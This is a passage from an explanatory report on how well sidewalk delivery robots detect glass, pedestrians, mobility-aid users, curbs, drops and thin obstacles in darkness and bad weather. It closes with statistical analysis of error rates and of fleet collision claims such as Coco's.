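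A time-of-flight camera facing clean glass records a small bright speckle where its light strikes the pane at right angles, surrounded by an area with no distance readings. The speckle gives the true distance to the pane, and its position in the image gives the pane's orientation. Objects behind the glass can fill the empty area with readings and hide this pattern. To remove those readings, an ultrasonic sensor measures the distance to the nearest object that reflects sound, and the software deletes all camera readings noticeably farther away. The software then searches for a round, bright speckle in an empty area, checks that it persists, and fills the area with a solid surface at the speckle's distance.

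The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the system detected.

| Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on, nothing behind the glass | 92.3% | 96% |
| 5 degrees off, nothing behind | 85.7% | 83.3% |
| Head-on, objects behind | 92.1% | 79.6% |
| Head-on, objects behind, no ultrasound | 80.2% | 65.7% |
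| 5 degrees off, objects behind | 100% | 41.3% |
| 5 degrees off, objects behind, no ultrasound | 100% | 41.3% |
| Room with glass on half its sides | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Hallway with large panes | 82.6% | 62% |
| Floor with glass around a central area | 91.2% | 50.4% |

Ultrasound clearly helped in the head-on test with a cluttered background. At 5 degrees it made no difference to recall, which Hopkins and colleagues attribute partly to where the speckle happened to fall. They also note that a fixed ultrasonic sensor becomes less reliable as the angle grows. Glass is smooth enough that it can reflect sound, as well as light, away from the sensor.

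Real buildings caused other failures. Some panes had stickers, which building managers often add so that people notice the glass, and these disabled the detector by preventing the speckle from forming. On the floor with the lowest recall, seven panes had objects within about 10 cm behind them, too close for the ultrasonic filter to separate from the glass.

Angle is a harder limit, because the camera's view is 56 degrees wide and the speckle lies outside the picture if the robot faces more than 28 degrees away from the perpendicular. A drone can turn to look, but a delivery robot that drifts sideways into a shelter while following the sidewalk might never face the pane. Speed also matters, because the system normally ran twice a second to leave computing power for flight. At that rate, a robot travelling at 1.6 metres per second would cover 80 cm between updates, although the system can run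 10 times a second if it has a whole processor core.

### Combining pictures with lidar geometry

GlassGuard, which Guo and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, can locate glass without light returning from the pane. An image-recognition network outlines the glass in the camera picture. The software then searches for lidar points on the surrounding frame, such as vertical posts and horizontal rails, and uses them to estimate the pane's position in metres, treating it as a flat surface.

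Some lidar proposals are wrong because the software has used a post in front of the glass or behind it. To catch these, GlassGuard estimates the pane's direction from the camera image alone. The line of the window's top edge in the image and the camera's centre define a plane that contains the real edge. The top edges of windows are normally horizontal, and only one direction in that plane is horizontal, so the software takes this as the pane's direction. It rejects a lidar proposal that differs from this direction by more than 30 degrees for short panes, about 11 degrees for a 4 m pane and 5 degrees for very long ones. The limit is stricter for longer panes because the same angular error displaces their ends farther.

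This check cannot reveal a pane drawn in the right direction but at the wrong distance. GlassGuard catches some of these errors as the robot moves, because a misplaced pane drifts out of alignment with the glass in later pictures. The software then deletes that pane. It also deletes any pane that crosses ground the lidar later identifies as walkable floor.

The tests of GlassGuard used recordings from a wheeled robot in nine building-scale scenes, over 2.1 km and more than an hour of driving. The scenes included glass doors, office partitions, balustrades and tinted windows, by day and by night. GlassGuard's coverage, the share of visible glass voxels that appeared in the map at least once, was 85.2% with a panoramic camera and 82.1% with an ordinary one. Two earlier methods, MonoGlass3D and GlassRecon, covered 61.0% and 44.4% using the same ordinary-camera pictures.

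GlassGuard also raised fewer false alarms. With the ordinary camera, its map contained an average of 16.7 falsely occupied voxels at a time, compared with 85.4 for GlassRecon and 290.2 for MonoGlass3D. MonoGlass3D covered 98.1% of the glass within 2 m of the robot, compared with 89.1% for panoramic GlassGuard, but it did so by marking much of the free space as glass and never removing these errors. GlassGuard covered more glass overall and is the better compromise for a robot that has to reach a destination, despite its lower coverage at close range.

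The method assumes flat, nearly vertical panes, and a frameless pane has few posts or rails for the lidar to detect. Processing each picture takes about 0.7 seconds on a laptop with a graphics processor. The test robot averaged less than 0.6 metres per second, but a delivery robot moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel more than a metre between updates.

### What 85% coverage means for a robot

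The remaining 15% of the glass never appeared in the map. A robot that relies on the map alone would treat those places as open, and its planner could route it through them. The danger depends on where the gaps are, which the coverage figure doesn't show. If GlassGuard misses a strip at the edge of each pane, the rest of the pane still appears on the map as an obstacle. If it misses 15 whole panes in every hundred, each of them looks like an opening the robot could drive through.

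The voxels in the main test were also 1 m wide, so a single missing one can leave a gap large enough for a small sidewalk robot to fit through. Panoramic coverage fell to 79.5% with 50 cm voxels and 60.1% with the finest grid tested. The system had mapped only 71.4% of the glass by the time the robot was 5 m away. The 85.2% figure also includes voxels that the software later deleted by mistake. The 89.1% figure within 2 m describes the map at each moment, but it counts glass as covered even if it was drawn in a neighbouring voxel. A surface drawn a metre behind the real pane would therefore count, although it would not stop the robot in time.

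The 15% coverage figure is a share of glass surface, not a collision rate, which would be a share of encounters or of kilometres driven. Collisions are much rarer than missing voxels because a robot passes most windows without heading toward them, and it may detect a pane late but still in time, or stop because of another sensor. However, a planner looks for free space, so it tends to route the robot through a pane that is missing from the map and lies on the direct route to the goal. Guo and colleagues show examples of planned paths that cross real glass when the map lacks it, but they scored the maps on recorded drives and did not count collisions.

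The TOPGN trials come closer to a collision rate because they count complete runs. But the 9 failures in 50 runs include robots that froze as well as robots that hit something, and every test setting contained a transparent obstacle or a mirror. Estimating collisions per delivery would require knowing how often an ordinary route leads a robot straight at a pane of glass, which none of these experiments measured.

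## How well do robots detect people, curbs and drop-offs, by day and in bad conditions?

Most sidewalk hazards reflect light far better than clean glass does, so when a robot misses a person or a curb, the cause is more likely to be its low viewpoint, software trained on unsuitable images, darkness or bad weather.

### Data recorded at robot height

Developers usually train and score pedestrian detectors on pictures taken from cars. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which introduces a collection of street-obstacle pictures, reviews earlier collections and finds that those recorded from vehicles, boats, drones and tractors differ from a sidewalk view in camera height, motion and mix of objects. Footage filmed by pedestrians is closer to a sidewalk view. *PEDESTRIAN* (2025) offers 340 phone videos of 29 kinds of sidewalk obstacle. Its best models score above 99% at naming the obstacle in a picture, which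 is easier than locating it. Pedestrians also hold their phones about twice as high as a small delivery robot's camera.

Data recorded by robots is older and mostly from indoors. *3DOF Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Learned from Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robot Deployment Data* (2017) describes a robot that drove more than 87 km along the corridors of a Vienna care home in 19 weeks, and another that recorded people in a university building with a lidar 0.8 m above the floor. *STCrowd* (2022) added dense crowds in which people block one another from view, and lists campus delivery robots as one use for the data.

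The most relevant recent test comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Coco Robotics, the company whose robot broke one of the Chicago shelters. Ma, Lin and colleagues recorded sidewalks with a camera and a lidar at several locations, by day and by night, for *Monocular 3D Occupancy Perception for Robots on Sidewalks via Hybrid 2D-3D Learning* (2026). Their software, WalkOCC, takes one camera image and divides the space up to 10 m ahead and 5 m to each side into 10 cm cubes. It labels each cube as free or as part of a pedestrian, curb, wall and so on.

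Each label's score is the overlap between the predicted and the true voxels, the same measure used for the glass-recognition networks. The table compares WalkOCC with FlashOcc, the strongest of five earlier methods. The last column gives the score for the labels that the researchers' software produced from camera and lidar data together.

| Label | WalkOCC | FlashOcc | Camera and lidar labels |
|---|---|---|---|
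| Sidewalk | 38.1% | 35.5% | 80.7% |
| Vehicle | 18.7% | 14.1% | 79.8% |
| Pedestrian | 14.6% | 8.8% | 64.4% |
| Gutter | 14.0% | 12.0% | 37.3% |
| Curb | 12.9% | 10.6% | 42.7% |
| Other obstacle | 7.5% | 6.8% | 26.1% |
| Cyclist | 4.2% | 3.3% | 13.7% |

Small position errors sharply reduce overlap, so a score of 14.6% does not mean that the software missed 85% of pedestrians. If the software draws a curb one voxel wide in the right shape but 10 cm too far away, the overlap is zero, although a robot could still avoid the curb. When Ma and colleagues doubled the voxel size to 20 cm in a separate test on daytime scenes, the overlap for all occupied space rose from 29% to 41%. Position errors therefore probably account for part of the low scores.

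The scores are still poor for a robot that has to pass people at arm's length. Ma and colleagues also added a path planner to the network and compared its predicted paths with the true maps. The robot's footprint overlapped an obstacle at 2.4% of the time steps. These were only predicted paths, so no robot hit anything, but a rough map seems to support mostly sensible routes and occasionally a bad one.

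### People close by and in crowds

A low camera sees less of a person as it gets closer. Suppose a camera sits 0.6 m above the ground, points straight ahead and covers 30 degrees above and below the horizontal. At 2 m, an adult 1.75 m tall fits in the picture. At 1 m, the camera sees them only from the feet to the chest, and at 0.5 m only from the knees to the hips. A detector trained on images of whole people may not recognise a person from such a partial view.

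*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors on street images from driving data and found that hiding a person's lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. That would favour a low robot, whose camera tends to lose sight of the head first. However, the people in those images were partly hidden behind other things, not cut off by the edge of the frame from a metre away, so the result may not apply to robots.

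Crowds also reduce detection by blocking the camera's view. A person half a metre wide who stands 1 m in front of the camera hides a strip 2.5 m wide at a distance of 5 m, which is wider than many sidewalks. A sensor 2 m up on the roof of a car would still detect anything above about 75 cm at that distance, over the person's head. No software can make a sidewalk robot detect a child hidden in this way. The robot can only slow down or use the child's last detected position.

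Tracking software lets a robot remember people it has briefly stopped detecting. *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot* (Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues, 2017) describes a filter that keeps predicting each person's position between detections by assuming constant velocity. Once the position becomes too uncertain, the software stops tracking them. This works for short gaps, but the software can't track a person who was never visible.

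Recall figures for people at close range come mainly from machines that resemble delivery robots in some respects only:

- **A cane for blind people.** *An Affordable AI-Integrated Smart Cane for Multimodal Mobility Assistance* (2026) describes a cane with a camera and an object detector. In about 120 indoor encounters with people, its recall was 91% and its precision 94%. Recall was 85% for chairs, 79% for doorways and 68% for potted plants.
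- **An orchard robot.** In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a neural network searched lidar data for people. It detected 642 and missed 77, a recall of 89%, and raised 101 false alarms. A version that also used the brightness of the returns raised only 11 false alarms but missed 126 people, a recall of 83%. Tree trunks and a rubbish bin were among the things it mistook for people.
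- **A sweeping robot.** A panel of roboticists, psychologists and safety experts tested a commercial sweeper in an underpass at Ulm's main station, as *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports. The robot avoided every person, bin and piece of luggage that the panel had placed in its way during a nine-minute run.

The sweeper missed no obstacles while the cane missed 9% of people, but these results are compatible, because one run with a handful of obstacles could easily contain no miss. The tasks also differ, since the cane's detector has to identify people, while a sweeper only has to detect that something solid is there. That is enough to avoid a collision, but not to predict what the obstacle will do next.

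### Children

Detectors trained for cars miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations, and the gap averaged 20 percentage points.

Whether this holds for a sidewalk robot depends on the cause. A child 1 m tall who stands 40 m from a car takes up few pixels, and people of any age are hard to detect at that size. At 5 m from a robot whose camera has a focal length of 700 pixels, the same child is 140 pixels tall, so that difficulty largely disappears. But if the training pictures contain few children, or few children crouching, running or sitting on the ground, the robot's detector will have the same weakness. Both causes probably contribute. The gap has appeared in so many detectors that a company using a driving detector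 on its robot should assume the gap exists until its own tests show otherwise.

A person's height also matters for sensors that cover a fixed level. The beam of a flat laser scanner at shin height hits a toddler's legs as reliably as an adult's, but an upper-body detector like the Vienna care-home robot's is designed to find shoulders at adult height.

### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

A robot's mistakes are especially dangerous for people who use mobility aids, because many cannot step aside or off a curb. Ordinary datasets label them as pedestrians or not at all. *DROW* (2016), an early exception, trained a network to find wheelchairs and walkers in 2D laser scans. To get enough examples, the researchers had one person constantly move around near the robot with a wheelchair or walker. Most of these aids were 1 to 6 m from the robot, which leaves little time to change course.

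Vasquez and colleagues later used a hospital robot and more than 17,000 images from a depth camera 1 m above the floor to measure how well a detector found five groups: pedestrians, people in wheelchairs, people in wheelchairs with someone pushing, people on crutches and people with walkers. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold finds more people but also raises more false alarms. Average precision summarises the share of detections that are correct as the threshold falls, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The robot's average precision ranged from 39.5% to 89.6% across the five groups, with a mean of 65%. It used only depth data, to protect patients' privacy, so it had no information about colour or texture.

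Newer detectors are better, but unevenly. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot and trained seven detectors on the images. The table shows results for two of the best. A detection counts as correct if its rectangle overlaps the true one by at least half and has the right label.

| Group | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
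| Wheelchair with someone pushing, as a unit | 98.3% | 97.1% |
| Wheelchair, self-propelled | 88.9% | 86.4% |
| Walker, resting | 79.5% | 77.7% |
| Walker, walking | 46.9% | 71.6% |
| No mobility aid | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| Cane | 16.2% | 16.6% |

The figure for canes is a poor measure of collision risk. The detectors often found the person but labelled them as a pedestrian without an aid, because a cane covers only a few pixels. A robot with this weakness would still stop for a cane user, but it might expect the person to step aside at normal speed, or it might plan a path through the spot where the cane is about to land.

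YOLOX's average precision, measured more strictly and across all groups, fell from 56% for people in full view to 13% for partly hidden people. Its recall was 80% for people in full view and 85% for partly hidden people, so it did not miss more people when they were partly hidden. The fall in average precision may come mostly from how the test assigns false alarms to each level of visibility.

Several conditions made detection easier in this test than on a sidewalk. The camera was mounted on a 4 m pole, and people overlap less when seen from that height than from knee height. Graduate students played the users and shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. All recordings came from one day in one place, so the detectors were trained and tested on the same equipment. They could score much lower on a real user with an unfamiliar wheelchair, seen from a height of 0.6 m.

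Neither set of labels includes mobility scooters, and this research doesn't test how well sidewalk robots recognise them. A scooter moves faster than a manual wheelchair and has a different outline, and the 2025 collision in Los Angeles involved one. A depth sensor would still detect such a large object, but a robot that mistakes it for a parked moped will predict its movement wrongly.

### Why a low robot sees a drop late

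An obstacle that stands on the ground puts something in front of the sensor. A drop takes something away. The vertical face of a curb or step points away from a robot that approaches from above, so no beam can reach it, and the edge also hides part of the lower ground behind it. Similar triangles give the size of this blind strip:

hidden ground = distance to the edge × depth of the drop ÷ height of the sensor.

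When a lidar is 0.6 m above the sidewalk and 5 m from a 15 cm drop at a curb, the edge hides the nearest 1.25 m of road (5 × 0.15 ÷ 0.6). The lidar records the sidewalk up to the edge, then a gap, then the road surface 15 cm lower. The software has to recognise this gap as a drop.

Gaps are normal, though, because a lidar's beams strike the ground in rings that spread apart with distance. The table compares the usual gap to the next ring with the gap that the curb causes, assuming beams half a degree apart.

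| Distance to the curb | Usual gap, sensor at 0.6 m | Gap behind the curb, sensor at 0.6 m | Gap behind the curb, sensor at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.07 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 m | 0.4 m | 1.25 m | 0.5 m |
| 10 m | 1.7 m | 2.5 m | 1 m |

The curb stands out clearly at 2 m but barely at 10 m. A low sensor has a wider blind strip beyond a drop, but its rings are also more widely spaced, so it has fewer points for detecting the drop. For a 5 cm drop at 5 m, the gap between rings is about 0.4 m, the same as on flat ground, and only the lower height of the next points reveals the drop. That height difference is unreliable evidence on a bumpy sidewalk, because a one-degree error in the robot's estimate of its own tilt makes ground 5 m away appear 9 cm too high or too low.

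Descending stairs are worse because the sensor's line of sight across the top edge must be at least as steep as the stairs to reach the steps. A typical flight, with steps 17 cm high and 28 cm deep, slopes at about 31 degrees. A sensor mounted 0.6 m above the floor can see the steps only within 1 m of the edge, which leaves 0.6 seconds before a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second arrives. A sensor mounted at 1.5 m sees the first step from 2.5 m away. Until then, the robot receives points only from the floor in front of the stairs and perhaps from a wall opposite.

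A lidar can miss a hole entirely. At 3 m, a hole 30 cm across spans about one degree of the view, enough for two beams, which hit its far wall within 6 cm of the top. At 5 m, the same hole spans 0.4 degrees and fits between two beams.

Missing lidar returns have many harmless causes, so a robot cannot simply stop at every gap in the data. *Virtual Surfaces and Attitude Aware Planning and Behaviours for Negative Obstacle Navigation* (2020) reports that its lidar could not reliably identify which beams had failed to return, or distinguish a surface beyond the sensor's range from one too close to measure. A smooth puddle can also leave the same empty patch as a hole. When a beam from a height of 0.6 m meets still water 5 m away, about half of its light reflects onward, and the faint remainder may not produce a reading.

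### What drop and curb detectors achieve

One remedy, used by the 2020 system, is to draw a virtual surface across the blind strip, at the greatest height the hidden ground could have without blocking the beams that passed above it. If even this best case is too steep to drive on, the robot treats the place as a drop; otherwise it moves closer for a better view. The researchers found that a fatal drop appeared on the robot's map seconds after the robot could have identified it, and they write that the robot was at significant risk of driving off the edge in that time. A sidewalk robot moving at 1.6 metres per second travels more than 3 m in two seconds. In tests, the researchers' robot often ended up on a slope where it could only slide downward.

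*Automatic Navigation Map Generation for Mobile Robots in Urban Environments* (2024) applies a similar idea to stored maps. The software adds artificial points in the blind area so that the program for detecting ordinary obstacles can also detect the jump in height. This also turns gaps from measurement noise into false drops, so a filter removes those that do not touch ground already marked as impassable. With a stored map, the robot does not risk detecting stairs too late, because their location is already recorded. The map helps only while the robot's position estimate is right and no new drop, such as an open cellar hatch, has appeared since the survey.

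Cameras can use colour and texture to find an edge. *Real-Time Freespace Segmentation on Autonomous Robots for Detection of Obstacles and Drop-Offs* (2019) describes a network trained to separate safe floor from ledges and downward stairs using a single camera. The paper notes that researchers had paid far more attention to standing obstacles than to drop-offs, which is still largely true seven years later.

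The best recent field result comes from *GuideTWSI* (2026), which tested a guide robot that uses a camera to detect tactile paving, the strips of raised domes that warn blind pedestrians of the road at many crossings. The robot stops when the nearest dome is close enough. At five outdoor sites it had not seen before, walking at 0.8 metres per second, it stopped correctly in 96.15% of trials, about 39 cm before the domes. That percentage corresponds to 25 successes in 26 trials, or a multiple of those numbers. If there were only 26 trials, the true failure rate could be almost 20%. The method also works only where there is tactile paving, and loading docks, canal edges and most ordinary curbs have none.

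Robots also need to recognise curb ramps, because a robot that stops on one can trap a wheelchair user in the road. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) tested a detector of sidewalk barriers on survey pictures. The detector found 84% of surface problems and 75% of obstacles, but only three of five curb ramps and two of six places where a ramp was missing. The two curb-ramp samples are too small to draw conclusions from, but they justify a larger test.

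Lidar-based curb detection for cars is more mature. Its main obstacle used to be that people had to mark curbs by hand in the training data. *Annotation-Free Detection of Drivable Areas and Curbs Leveraging LiDAR Point Cloud Maps* (2026) used software to generate the labels from maps. Three detectors trained on these labels scored less than 0.5% below versions trained on human labels, on a measure that combines precision and recall. A robot company could use the same approach to collect data at sidewalk height, but the detectors would need new tests there, because a robot on the sidewalk looks over the curb's edge instead of facing its vertical side as a car on the road does.

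Pointing a sensor straight down avoids this geometric problem. Household cleaning robots detect drops with infrared sensors on their underside. eufy's *Is the S1 robot safe to run on uneven surfaces* says the robot detects drops of 11.5 cm or more, and Narwal's *How Does the Robot Vacuum Detect Stairs?* says the sensors may fail on stairs lower than 10 cm and on extremely dark floors. Such a sensor can't detect an edge until it passes over it. That is enough for a vacuum cleaner that can stop within a few centimetres, but a 35 kg robot moving at walking pace would usually detect the edge too late to keep its front wheels from going over.

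### Low, thin and hanging objects

Few lidar beams hit small objects on the ground, too. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) works out which obstacles a particular lidar program can detect. The program compares three consecutive points, one above the other, to separate obstacles from ground. An obstacle tall enough to be hit by more than two beams is detectable without further conditions, while detecting a lower one depends on its distance and the program's threshold. If the lidar is 0.6 m above the ground and its beams are half a degree apart, three beams hit a 15 cm object at 5 m, but only one or two hit it at 10 m. A slow robot has the advantage here because it still has time to react if it first detects the object at 5 m.

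Indoor robots with lidar that scans a single flat plane can miss obstacles near the floor. In *Depth-Aware Path Planning and Collision Avoidance for Robotic Nursing Assistants* (2026), a robot's lidar missed a bottle on the floor, but its depth camera detected it, and the robot steered around it. *Omobot* (2024) reports one collision in 30 minutes of driving around a room. It gives office chairs as a typical cause, because a scanner can detect a chair's central stem but miss the feet, which stick out farther.

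*Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) measured how much of a scene is missed by a lidar that scans in a single flat plane. Around moving people, lidar alone marked 957 map cells as occupied, while lidar combined with depth estimated from a camera image marked 2,000. The additional cells included parts of people's bodies above the lidar's scanning height. A higher count does not necessarily mean a more accurate map. In a corridor where reflective surfaces had disabled the robot's depth sensor, the estimated depth alone marked 36% fewer cells than the lidar.

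Chains, cables and barrier arms are thin and have a gap underneath. A horizontal chain 1 cm thick covers 0.1 degrees at 5 m, so it can sit between two lidar beams half a degree apart until the robot is about 1.1 m away. At 5 m, the chain is between one and two pixels thick in the image from a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels. A stereo camera with side-by-side lenses also has difficulty measuring the distance to a horizontal cable, because every stretch of the cable looks alike and the software cannot tell how far it has shifted between the two images.

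Self-driving cars have hit such barriers despite carrying far more sensors than a sidewalk robot. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had investigated a series of these collisions, which happened at low speed and injured nobody. Slow driving and a combination of lidar, radar and cameras did not prevent them. The recall does not establish that the cars failed to detect the barriers, since planning software can also misjudge a detected chain as something the car may drive through.

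Whether a raised obstacle blocks a sidewalk robot depends on the height of both. A barrier arm 90 cm above the ground would block a car or DoorDash's Dot but pass over the body of a Starship robot. A chain between two bollards at 50 cm would block the Starship robot. A robot's sensors therefore have to cover everything up to its full height, including any flag or antenna.

### Darkness

Ma and colleagues directly compared day and night on sidewalks. They trained their networks on daytime scenes from one tourist area, then tested them on the same kind of area after dark and on all test scenes except the daytime tourist ones. The scores are the average overlap across all labels.

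| Test scenes | WalkOCC | FlashOcc |
|---|---|---|
| Same area, day | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| Same area, night | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| All except same area by day | 10.3% | 9.0% |

WalkOCC's score fell by more than half in the dark, and FlashOcc's fell by two thirds. Both scores fell by a little under half on the wider set, but that set includes night scenes as well as new places, so it does not show how much a new district lowers scores in daylight. Training explains part of the loss at night. WalkOCC was trained on 2,200 additional street images without lidar data, and a version trained without those images scored only 5.7% at night.

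In a further experiment, the researchers added night pictures to the extra training data, which helped but did not close the gap. The score peaked at 9.9% when 60% of the extra pictures were taken at night, and fell to 8.7% at 90%. The researchers suspect that the network then saw too little variety, and that blur and headlight glare made the night labels less accurate.

These results apply to robots that depend on a camera. A robot with lidar can still map obstacles in the dark, but it loses mainly the ability to recognise them. This still matters for traffic signals, which have no useful shape for lidar to measure.

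### Rain, fog, snow and dirty lenses

Researchers on self-driving cars study bad weather with corruption benchmarks such as KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, which add simulated rain, snow, fog, glare or sensor faults to camera images and lidar point clouds from recorded drives. They then compare the same detector's accuracy on the clean and altered versions. Detectors that used only cameras were especially vulnerable, while those that combined cameras with lidar lost less accuracy. This ranking is useful for choosing a robot's sensors, but the sizes of the drops apply to cars, because the simulations use automotive sensors at automotive distances. Ma and colleagues' sidewalk tests cover darkness, new places and other robots, but they do not isolate the effect of weather.

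For fog, physics gives a fair idea of what changes. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which fog reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. The loss compounds with every metre:

remaining share = 0.05^(distance ÷ visibility).

In fog with 50 m visibility, a car's camera receives 5% of the direct light from an object 50 m away. Lidar receives only 0.25% because its pulse has to cross the fog twice. For a robot that only needs to see 5 m ahead, the figures are 74% for a camera and 55% for lidar. Fog that blinds a fast car's sensors should therefore leave a slow robot's view of the next few metres mostly intact. When crossing a street, however, the robot has to detect vehicles at the same distances as a car does.

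Droplets close to the sensor can cause false alarms, because they reflect some light straight back and can appear in the lidar data as an object a metre away. A self-driving car's software may discard isolated points at that range as noise, but a sidewalk robot cannot do so as freely because the points might be a real leg or leash. As a result, the robot may stop when only droplets are in front of it.

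Rain and snow also change how the ground appears to sensors. Puddles look like holes, as described above, and 15 cm of snow in the gutter hides a 15 cm curb. The sensors then correctly detect a flat surface, but the snow will not support the robot's wheels.

Dirt on the sensor probably affects low robots more than cars, because the robots' lenses sit where wheels and shoes throw up spray. A water drop 4 mm wide on a cover 1 cm in front of a small lens blurs about 23 degrees of the view, which is a strip 2 m wide at a distance of 5 m. The blur stays in the same part of the picture, so a person who walks toward the robot within that strip can remain hidden the whole way.

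## How often does a robot misread its surroundings?

There is no single error rate for robots, because people measure errors in different ways. Researchers testing a detector count the pictures or labelled objects it gets wrong. Pedestrians want to know how often an approaching robot will fail to detect them. Companies and cities track collisions and miles. A robot can do well on one measure and badly on another, and converting between them requires information that is seldom public.

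### Frames, encounters and miles

Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames, and a robot takes ten frames of one pedestrian before it has to brake. If every frame fails independently, the probability of ten misses in a row is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one encounter in ten billion. A fleet that met a million pedestrians a day would have one such miss about every 27 years.

Real frames do not fail independently, because a dark coat or a dirty lens affects the whole encounter. Suppose that such causes make the detector miss 1% of pedestrians in every frame, and that it misses each of the others at random in about 9% of frames. It still misses about 10% of frames overall, but now

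encounter miss rate = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The robot misses one pedestrian in a hundred throughout its approach. A faster camera would not lower this 1% rate, because extra frames reduce only the random misses, which already affect far fewer than one encounter in a billion. If the detector missed only the same 10% of pedestrians in every frame, its per-frame and per-encounter miss rates would both be 10%. A per-frame miss rate of 10% is therefore consistent with a per-encounter miss rate anywhere from one in ten billion to one in ten.

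To measure the encounter rate, a tester has to follow each hazard through the robot's whole approach and count a detection as a miss if it comes too late for the robot to stop. The trials of the tactile-paving robot and of TOPGN come close to this because they score complete runs, but most benchmarks for detecting people and curbs score single frames.

Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a robot often. At ten frames a second, a camera takes 288,000 frames in an eight-hour day, so one false alarm per thousand frames would stop the robot 288 times a day. A developer can make the robot respond only to hazards detected in three consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, this rule would reduce them to about one every nine years. But a shadow or poster that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably do so in the next two. The rule also delays every correct detection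 by two frames, during which a robot moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 32 cm.

Getting from encounters to miles takes two more numbers:

collisions per mile = encounters per mile × encounter miss rate × share of misses that end in contact.

A fleet's collision rate per mile doesn't show how often its robots miss hazards unless we also know how often they encountered them. Suppose a fleet hits one pane of glass in a million miles, and every missed pane in a robot's path leads to a collision. The robots missed 1% of the panes if they headed straight at glass 100 times in that distance, but half if they did so only twice.

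How often a missed hazard leads to a collision also depends on the hazard. The Chicago resident who started a petition against the robots said that when one came toward his family, they instinctively got out of its way, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Pedestrians who do this prevent collisions whether or not the robot has detected them. A bus shelter cannot move, so a robot that misses people and glass equally often will hit glass more often. This may partly explain why so many of the recorded collisions involve glass.

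### One collision in more than a million miles

The best-known field figure comes from Coco. After one of its robots broke the Chicago bus shelter, Coco's Carl Hansen said this was the first time in more than one million miles of deliveries that one of its robots had hit "a structure like this", The Spokesman-Review reported. Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents* includes the same claim, but this is not independent confirmation because the claim also comes from the company.

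One event in a million miles suggests a rate of one per million, but a single event is weak evidence, since a fleet with a much higher or lower true rate could easily have had exactly one collision by chance. The Poisson distribution describes how much chance matters here. It applies to events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If a fleet should average λ collisions over a given distance, then

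probability of no collisions = e^(−λ),

probability of exactly one = λ × e^(−λ).

A 95% interval leaves out the values of λ that would make the observed count surprisingly high or low. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of one or more collisions is 2.5%, so 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ = 0.025. The upper limit is the value at which the probability of at most one collision is 2.5%, so (1 + λ) × e^(−λ) = 0.025 and λ = 5.57.

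Coco's figure is therefore compatible with anything from about 0.03 to 5.6 such collisions per million miles, or from one every 40 million miles to one every 180,000. This range accounts only for chance, not for the figure's other defects.

Coco produced these figures itself, and outsiders have no log to check them against. The mileage is plausible. Food On Demand reported that Coco had completed nearly 500,000 deliveries around the time it expanded to Chicago, more than a year before the crash. At about 1.4 miles per delivery, the average that Starship's totals imply, those deliveries would come to about 700,000 miles. The number of collisions is harder to judge. "A structure like this" might mean bus shelters, glass walls or any fixed object, and it leaves out people, cars, bicycles, curbs and holes. The robots could have bumped into many pedestrians in the same million miles without contradicting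 the statement.

Coco also gave its total mileage because of the crash. If the miles run exactly up to the first collision, a slightly different formula applies, and the upper limit falls from 5.6 to 3.7. Selection has a larger effect, because reporters ask a company about its safety record when one of its robots has just hit something. An estimate based on such statements will tend to be too high for the industry as a whole. Rounding may also make the estimate too high, because "more than one million" could be well above a million. In the May article republished by GRASP Lab, Hansen still gave the total as more than a million miles.

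Coco's remote operators also helped steer during those miles, so the figure describes robots and people working together. Operators will have steered around some hazards that the sensors missed, but an operator's decision also contributed to the one recorded collision. The software alone could have a higher or lower rate. The Poisson calculation also assumes a constant rate, but Coco has changed its technology and moved into new cities since it began delivering in 2020.

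### How many miles would be enough?

A company that wants to show that collisions are very rare needs a great many miles, even if nothing goes wrong. When a fleet has driven some distance without a collision, the highest rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean record would have a probability of 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate corresponds to three expected collisions. Statisticians call this the rule of three:

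upper limit on the rate = 3 ÷ miles without an event.

To show that a certain kind of collision happens less than once per 10 million miles, a fleet must drive 30 million miles without one. If any occur during the test, it must drive farther. This standard isn't excessive, because a fleet of 2,000 robots that each drove 10 miles a day would cover 7.3 million miles a year and, at one collision per 10 million miles, would still have one about every 16 months.

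| Collisions during the test | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

Starship has published a larger total distance than Coco, but it is still too small for this purpose. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) gives 22 million kilometres (13.7 million miles) up to April 2026. Even with no collisions, that distance would only show a collision rate below one per 4.6 million miles.

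The same announcement reports about 200 million road crossings in total, or nine per kilometre, and 125,000 crossings a day. These figures imply that the fleet drives roughly 8,500 miles a day, so it would need nearly ten years to cover 30 million miles. By then Starship would have changed the cameras and software many times, and the early miles would be weak evidence of how the robots then in use perform.

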